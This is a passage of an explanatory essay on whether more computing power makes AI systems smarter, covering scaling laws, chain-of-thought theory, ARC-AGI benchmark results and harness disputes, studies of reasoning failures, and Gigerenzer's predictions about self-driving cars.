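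To test a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine how capable a model is.

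Their results imply a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, mentions later work that found a lower ratio was best for higher-quality data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately go far above 20 tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run. This uses more training compute than necessary but saves compute on every question the model answers.

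### The rising price of improvement

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, argued that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve in the same way. In the theoretical best case, statistical error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the number of parameters must grow with the data, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two, compute rises 16-fold. Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

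The models they collected from 1,058 papers did much worse than this. On ImageNet, compute grew roughly as the ninth power, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. The estimate ranges from the seventh to almost the fourteenth power, and compute explained only 43% of the differences in performance. Using a related measure based on developers' hardware, they projected that lowering the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion.

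They didn't expect anyone to spend this much. The projections assumed that methods and hardware would stay as they were in 2020, and the paper was meant to show how much both would have to improve. This is a strong argument against waiting for bigger computers to solve everything, the attitude Gigerenzer criticises. However, more computing power still improves accuracy, even if the improvement is expensive, so the argument supports only the weak compute claim.

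### Lower loss and better answers

People use language models for tasks such as answering questions or writing code, and performance on these tasks follows loss less closely than the smooth curves suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, July 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance followed a clean linear trend after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, it was noisy, stayed flat, rose and fell, got worse with scale or improved suddenly.

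The trend could also depend on how the experiment was set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. On a test of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

The 39% includes only tasks with predictable improvement. Models also got better on some of the other tasks, but nobody could have forecast those gains from smaller models. This can happen because a gradual gain in the reliability of each step can look like a new ability. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

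### More steps before an answer

For some problems, a model that answers immediately will fail however fast its hardware is. One example is finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would update the order after each instruction. A transformer that answers immediately passes the whole list through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of operations one after another. A longer list gives each layer more to process but does not add layers.

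*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates this limit to standard classes in the theory of computation. Earlier work had shown that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth, built from simple logic gates and majority-vote gates, whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. If the model first writes intermediate tokens, usually called its chain of thought, and reads them back, each token adds another pass through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this helps for an input of length n.

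| Intermediate steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a number of steps |

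The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that transformers can simulate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. The limits for short chains depend on unproven but widely accepted assumptions, for example that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve quickly. The positive results apply to a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

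*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a problem equivalent to the five cups, with 60 possible final arrangements. Small transformers that wrote down the result after each instruction were right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing. The extra computation helped only because each step built on the result of the one before.

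Deeper networks that answered without intermediate steps also did better, but each had a limit. A network with two layers could follow about eight instructions, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. This is evidence against the strong compute claim, because the two-layer network fails on a list of 30 instructions however fast its hardware is, while a deeper network of the same design succeeds. Intermediate steps remove the limit without making the network larger.

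Real language models fall well short of what the theory allows. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved a version of the problem written in words 62% of the time with four instructions and 29% with eight. Beyond eight, it was right at most 7.5% of the time, even with its full chain of thought. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, four open models lost between 52 and 60 percentage points when the researchers replaced their intermediate text with filler. The largest model scored highest without that text, at 33%. Larger models could therefore do more in one pass, but the share of problems that depended on written steps stayed about the same.

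More steps can only work out the consequences of information the model already has or can look up. They help with counting, planning and proof, but not in Gigerenzer's river example, where the crucial information is missing.

### What "smarter" could mean

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a broad definition in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

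Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments have the most weight. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula is an ideal rather than a practical test. It contains no penalty for using computing power or data. By this standard, any extra compute that improves performance across many tasks makes a system smarter, and the strong compute claim is false.

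Chollet, whose early criticism of deep learning anticipated Gigerenzer's, rejected such definitions in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system skill at a particular task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. A program that plays perfect Hex after millions of games may therefore be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after ten.

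Under this definition, only part of the gain from more compute counts as intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer training examples, so size improves one kind of learning efficiency. But a developer who follows Hoffmann and colleagues also increases the training data in the same proportion as model size, and the skill that comes from the extra data doesn't count as intelligence. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how well systems learn new tasks from a few examples.

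Griffiths goes further and makes limited computing power part of the definition of rationality. In his account, called resource rationality, a rational agent follows the procedure that best balances good results against the time and computation needed to get them. He uses this to explain why people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. Someone who has time to imagine only a few outcomes would usually miss a rare disaster if they imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability. It is safer for terrible outcomes to come to mind more often, even though this biases the estimate. An agent with more computing power may make better decisions, but it is more rational in Griffiths's sense only if it uses that power well, which comes close to making Gigerenzer right by definition.

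Gigerenzer mentions intuition and common sense, and standard tests of common sense give his view some support, at least for older models. On Winogrande, where a model must work out which person or object a sentence refers to, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 70.2% and Gopher 70.1%, although Gopher used about 1.6 times as much training compute by the 6ND formula. Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, scored 74.9%. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, however, Gopher scored 79.3% and GPT-3 60.5%. The models also differed in their training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of compute.

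### The school bus

Gigerenzer's own example combines two abilities, learning from few examples and not mistaking yellow stripes for a bus. The stripes come from a 2015 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used simulated evolution to produce patterns that a network trained on ImageNet would label with great confidence. The network labeled one pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus.

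Part of the explanation is that such a network must choose among the 1,000 categories it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". It gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, the formula to which Naim and colleagues traced errors in transformers. If the stripes give the bus category a score of 12 and every other category scores 0, the bus gets a probability of 99.4%. That figure only reflects how much better the pattern matches a bus than it matches the other categories, such as a goldfish or a teapot.

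Newer vision models don't have this restriction. The texts that CLIP chooses from can include "a pattern of yellow stripes", and chatbots that accept pictures can describe what is in them without a fixed list of labels. But when researchers at OpenAI showed CLIP an apple with a paper label that read "iPod" in 2021, it classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers also continue to find small, calculated changes to pictures that people barely notice but that mislead large vision models. More data and compute have removed some of these errors, but the models still don't see the way people do.

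When comparing how many examples each needs, Gigerenzer counts the network's entire training but only the child's experience of school buses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 63 million seconds. At three glances a second, that is roughly 190 million views of the world, in the same range as the 400 million pictures used to train CLIP. The child has learned about wheels, windows and vehicles before first seeing a school bus. A broadly trained network can likewise learn a new category from a few pictures or a description in words.

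This estimate favors the network in one respect, because most of the child's glances show the same few rooms and people, while CLIP's pictures came from all over the web and each had a caption. The child probably still learns more from less variety. But broad training, which takes a great deal of computing power, has reduced the number of pictures a network needs for each new object, so the example no longer shows that networks need thousands.

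### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

Sutton's 2019 essay, the best-known case for relying on computing power, singles out two general methods, search and learning. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same happened later in Go, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods replaced systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first but then stopped improving results and hindered methods that could use more compute.

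Thompson and colleagues simulated data in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. An "expert" model used 10 factors, nine of which were relevant. A flexible model considered all 1,000 and used a penalty to set most of their weights to zero. With little data, the expert model predicted better. As the data grew, the expert model stopped improving because it lacked one of the relevant factors, and the flexible model overtook it.

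Because the flexible model didn't know which factors mattered, it needed 175 observations to do as well as a model given the right 10 factors did with 15. Without the penalty, it would have needed 1,500. Sutton's lesson therefore depends on a supply of data that grows along with computing power. Self-play provides that supply in Go and Hex, but investors have no equivalent and would need centuries of comparable returns before optimisation beat an equal split. Sutton's argument and Gigerenzer's stable-world principle are compatible here, because computing power overtakes human insight where a system can keep generating or collecting relevant examples, and human insight remains valuable elsewhere.

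The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the network architectures and assembled and labelled the datasets. The convolutional networks used in vision, for example, were designed with the built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks added that the growth of computing power was slowing and that its energy costs were becoming a problem.

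Brooks is right that successful systems contain a great deal of human design. But Sutton would accept much of that design, because it helps a general method use computing power better and doesn't tell the system what to conclude. For example, the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found for balancing model size and data contains no knowledge about any of the 57 subjects in the exam, yet it improved the score in most of them.

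### Computing power or better methods?

Developers usually adopt new methods and larger computers together, which makes their effects hard to separate. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an exception. Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it performed better on most tests. According to Epoch, OpenAI had focused less on training a larger model on more text and more on teaching a smaller one to reason.

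This shows that a system can get smarter without more training compute. But a model that reasons at length uses more compute for each answer, so it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. OpenAI had partly shifted compute from training to use, and Jones's players could do the reverse.

Researchers can also estimate how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same performance. In a 2024 study of language models, Epoch researchers and their colleagues estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over five years, the efficiency gain would be between 20-fold and 4,000-fold. For image recognition, Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of better methods were worth a tenfold increase in compute,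 or about 2.2-fold a year.

The estimates are so far apart that nobody can say precisely how much of the recent progress would have happened on older hardware. The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. Thompson and colleagues suggest that finding better methods may itself take more computing power, because researchers have to test them. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues needed more than 400 training runs to find out how to get a better model from the same amount of computing power.

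## How do current systems do on tasks they have not met before?

Better methods and more computing power have together greatly raised scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet introduced in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't prepare by memorising answers. Training larger models on more text made little difference at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Scores on the first two versions have since passed 90%, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model scored 99.9% on the third.

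### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with up to 30 rows and columns. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one of the 2019 puzzles, green lines run across a black background, and every area they enclose turns yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. A language model has to do this by in-context learning.

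ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps. In one puzzle, a key shows which colour belongs to shapes with one, two or three holes, and the test-taker must count the holes in other shapes and recolour them. People take an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

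The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests and an annual contest. It describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. The winning score rose to 53.5% in 2024 because of a new technique, test-time training on the examples in each puzzle. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 88%.

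Systems improved faster on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The best score was 3.0% when ARC Prize published its paper on the benchmark in May 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a game called FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player can discover this only by clicking on tiles and watching what happens. Later levels use the same rules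 and add new ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a actions, the system earns

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves is free. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A level the system doesn't finish earns nothing.

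These rules make low scores hard to interpret. A system that finished only the first of five levels, using as many actions as a person, would score 6.7% on that game. One that finished every level but used four times as many actions as a person would score 6.25%. The score isn't the share of games solved, though the commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took GPT-5.6's 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten.

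The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. An ordinary person may well fail some of the games. Official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the Foundation deliberately made harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind.

The leading models did very badly at first. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the Foundation's paper, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the model's original score as 0.25%. At that time the human standard was the second-best of the ten players, which is harder to match than the current standard.

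To study these failures for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then used AI coding tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the findings, which cover 160 runs. In the game cd82, the player must turn a bucket and pour paint to copy a small picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had to line up the bucket before pouring.

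Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 identified a game about combinations of keys as possibly the arcade game Breakout, because it had what looked like bricks at the top and a paddle below. The model wasted its moves on this wrong theory. Relying on such a resemblance is a shortcut, much like relying on grass to recognise a cow.

### A dispute over the test software

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8% on 9 July. Fifteen days later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. OpenAI then objected that the test software, or harness, had lowered its own model's score.

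A harness passes each picture of the game to the model and returns the model's chosen action. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's visible reply for the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but OpenAI's models lost their hidden reasoning after every action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI described a run with two settings enabled in its programming interface. One kept the hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarised older material when the conversation got too long. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it completed all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

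Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of it, but considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both kinds of software.

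| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, scores obtained with different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did so too. But its headline overcorrects, because both the harness and the model mattered, and the model mattered more. In the table, changing the harness adds 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, while changing the model adds 55 points with the standard harness and 62 with the other.

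The second column is probably the better test of Gigerenzer's argument. A person playing a game remembers why they made the last move, and a system that has to restart its reasoning every turn has a handicap unrelated to how unfamiliar the game is. Neither setting gives the system information about the games. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which lets every company's model play under the same conditions, and ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to manage without special memory features.

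Scores from software written with knowledge of particular games are much less informative. In one test by the Foundation, a harness developed at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. By 29 July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* included a self-reported score of 100% on the public games. The Foundation doesn't treat such scores as evidence of general ability, because anyone can study those games in advance. It released its own program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

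By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't give the harness for each score, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the systems probably used their companies' own memory features. The ARC Prize 2026 contest offers separate prizes for open-source systems on ARC-AGI-3, including a first milestone prize of $37,500.

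### Thinking for longer

Part of the rise came from inference compute. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that in December 2024, o3-preview solved 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $200 each and 88% at over $1,000 each. The same model solved more puzzles when it could do more calculation, which counts against the strong reading of the compute claim.

Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, for about $0.49 a puzzle, a four-hundredth of the earlier price. Price is a rough guide to computation, since hardware and profit margins also change, but a fall this large means that developers had found ways to get the same result with far less computation per answer. On ARC-AGI-2, the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle with a model of only four billion parameters, trained on artificial puzzles. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according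 to ARC Prize.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come from one model with different amounts of reasoning before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | With provider's memory features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
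| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score and reduced the total cost. A model that thinks longer before each move may need fewer moves, and each move requires sending the game back to the model, so more reasoning per move can reduce the total computation. However, using no reasoning at all did better than using a little, and there is no obvious explanation in the results.

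With the memory features, the model already scored 96.7% without extra reasoning, so adding it made little difference. Keeping track of what it had learned seems to have been a bigger obstacle for this model than reasoning enough about each move.

Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But Astra needed less experience than the testers did. At maximum effort with its memory features, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This comparison matters more under Chollet's definition, which is based on experience rather than electricity. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as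 efficiently as people do.

### Training on similar puzzles

A high score on unfamiliar puzzles means less if a company has trained its model on millions of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. The puzzles kept private for testing will then rarely differ much from ones the model has practised.

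The Foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The model used this code correctly although its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the code. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, but this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice. OpenAI had been more open about training o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

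People bring experience to these tests too. Someone who has played computer games for years knows that keys usually move things and that a new level usually builds on the last one. The Foundation tries to allow for this by avoiding letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and using only what it calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that one shape can be inside another. It also measures novelty directly, and treats two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half the length of two separate solutions.

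The scores in *Results* show that a model can do well on grid puzzles and very badly in games. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Practice on grid puzzles could explain the gap between Inkling's scores, as could a weakness in long tasks or a less favourable harness.

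Nobody outside the companies can say whether Astra and its rivals trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3. Official scores are supposed to exclude models prepared for the test, but the Foundation can only do this "to the extent possible". The private games differ from the public ones, which makes copying harder, but a company could build thousands of varied games of its own to train on. If Astra's developer did this, Astra would resemble CLIP, which recognised drawings because its training data included drawings. Astra could still handle many new games, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it performs on tasks for which nobody had made practice material.

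Part of people's lead in March 2026 may also have come from seeing the games better rather than from being better at discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings of characters in place of pictures. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the systems. The copies are inexact, though, because some of the original puzzles are spatial.

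### A more general ability

Practice and software are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Astra wrote compact notes that combined the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and a plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, the network didn't need to contain a solution already, because Astra could write a program to solve it. It started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and then a model of how the guards moved, and checked the program's predictions against the game.

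ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize was much less optimistic a few months earlier, when it wrote in a paper that machines able to adapt efficiently to new fields were still well out of reach, and that AI reasoning remained tied to what a model already knew. It is now cautious mainly because the test is limited to closed games with fixed goals, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

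That last limit matters most for the instability claim. In Gigerenzer's terms, an ARC-AGI-3 game is a stable world that the player doesn't know yet, because its rules don't change once the player has learned them. Astra's score is strong evidence against the idea that deep learning must fail whenever the rules are new, but it doesn't show how well deep learning copes when the rules change. A test closer to his claim would wait until the middle of a level, change what a key does without notice, and compare how many moves people and AI systems need to recover. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides some of the material for such a test, including records of people thinking aloud as they play the existing games and notes on when they recognise and correct their errors.

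### Small changes to school problems

Other experiments slightly change problems that models already solve. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 arithmetic problems from a well-known set for schoolchildren into templates whose names and numbers a program could replace. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested about 25 models. A model that had learned how to solve a problem should still solve it when 12 apples are changed to 17.

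Most models did a little worse on the new versions. GPT-4o's score barely fell, while some small models lost several points. Scores also varied between versions of the test, partly by chance. If a model solves 90% of problems, its score will typically vary by about three points between random sets of 100, because √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03. Some new versions also used larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

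Accuracy fell much further when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, the best model tested, by about 32 for GPT-4o and by over 65 for the small model Phi-3-mini.

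The models seem to have learned a shortcut of using every number they are given, because school problems rarely contain one that the solution doesn't need. People who have done many such problems may make the same mistake, but the experiment had no human comparison group. The reasoning model lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o, so the weakness was already more severe in some models than others in 2024.

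### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, another Apple paper with several of the same authors, tested reasoning models on puzzles that got longer while their rules stayed the same. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and some were also tested in non-reasoning versions. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles included getting rival pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

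Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that length, the models began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made almost no difference.

Small error rates add up over long solutions, so even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a model has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. A person writing out the moves by hand would probably make a mistake too. The sudden collapse in performance could therefore happen without a sudden loss of understanding.

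Alex Lawsen made other objections in a reply that listed Claude Opus as a co-author, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limit. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the models were marked as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one. He later said that the reply had begun partly as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

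The output limit can't explain all the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens to write down, a ten-disk puzzle needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000, yet the models had already failed by that size. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, from July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Madrid repeated two of the tests. Even when allowed to solve the disk puzzle in stages, models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the river puzzles had a solution, however, the models solved cases with over 100 pairs.

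One of Apple's original observations is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and appears all over the web, while larger river-crossing puzzles are rare. The model's performance seems to have depended more on how familiar the puzzle was than on how many steps it took.

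### Reasoning outside the training distribution

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so it is hard to show that a type of problem is new to a model. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025) by training small language models from scratch on only strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

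The models learned to apply two operations in sequence and to write down the intermediate result. One operation replaced each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, and the other shifted all the letters by one position. Of the four possible pairs, the test used the first operation twice in a row. Models trained on that pair got 100% of the answers right, but models trained only on the other three pairs got 0.01% right, even though they had practised both operations. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on slightly shorter and longer strings.

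A small amount of further training on the missing pair quickly fixed the failure. Zhao and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning largely reproduces patterns from training and breaks down outside them. This is a reasonable conclusion about their own models, which had only a few layers and were trained only on letter puzzles, so they had no chance to learn that operations can usually be combined in any order. Large language models have seen many examples of this in mathematics and code. As in Marcus's test with even numbers, the researchers had complete control over the training data, but their models were very different from the systems people use.

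None of these experiments included the models that later did well on ARC-AGI-3. Qwen3-32B collapsed in a similar way in the 2026 five-cups test by He and colleagues, but it is a fairly small open model from 2025. It would be useful to know whether Astra also subtracts the small kiwis. Until someone repeats the tests on the newest models, they are good evidence of how models failed in 2024 and 2025, but only a reason to suspect that the newest ones fail in the same way.

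### Detours in Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for such a hidden weakness in a network that seemed to have mastered its task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Nearly all the routes the trained networks produced were valid.

The researchers then forced detours by randomly replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal ones, and the network had to find its way from there. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A 40-step route has a 1 − 0.99^40 = 33% chance of at least one detour, so if that length is typical, most of the routes with a detour must have failed.

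Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the network's directions. It contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. The network could reproduce ordinary journeys, but it often failed to track its location once it left them, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have planned a new route.

How well the networks handled detours depended greatly on their training data. The network that failed was trained on shortest routes, which use a city's streets in a fairly predictable way. Another network handled detours much better after training on random walks, in which a traveller turns at random and visits many odd combinations of streets. As with CLIP's pictures, more varied examples made a network more robust. But there were also far more random walks than shortest routes, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety.

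The detours in this experiment took the network to unusual places in a city whose streets never changed. Like KataGo, it failed because the situations were unfamiliar. A closed road is a harder problem, because even a previously perfect map would be wrong, and a driver has to notice the barrier before planning a way round it.

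## What do self-driving cars show about an unpredictable setting?

A driverless taxi regularly meets closed roads, and may also meet floods, power cuts and police officers directing traffic by hand. Gigerenzer uses driving to illustrate the stable-world principle, his rule that complex algorithms work best in stable situations. He predicted that nobody will build a car that can drive itself everywhere, and that cities will change to suit self-driving cars that can't. Nobody has built such a car, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers among human drivers on ordinary American streets.

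### Level 4 and Level 5

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car does all the driving and can stop safely if something goes wrong, but it works only in certain areas or conditions. This description follows the summary of SAE's definition in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

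Gigerenzer told Fractal that a Level 5 car would drive safely "under the full range of driving conditions without any human backup". SAE's standard is a little easier to meet, because it covers only conditions in which a typical skilled person could reasonably drive. A Level 5 car may therefore wait out a flood or a blizzard.

In his 2022 book, quoted on the blog performativebafflement, Gigerenzer predicted that "There will be no self-driving cars (Level 5 automation)." He expected people to instead redesign cities and roads to give algorithms the predictable surroundings they need, for example with wired highways that ban human drivers. In the Fractal interview, he acknowledged that Level 4 cars already existed, but thought they would need the people around them to behave more predictably, which might eventually mean an end to human driving.

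### Driverless taxis in late 2026

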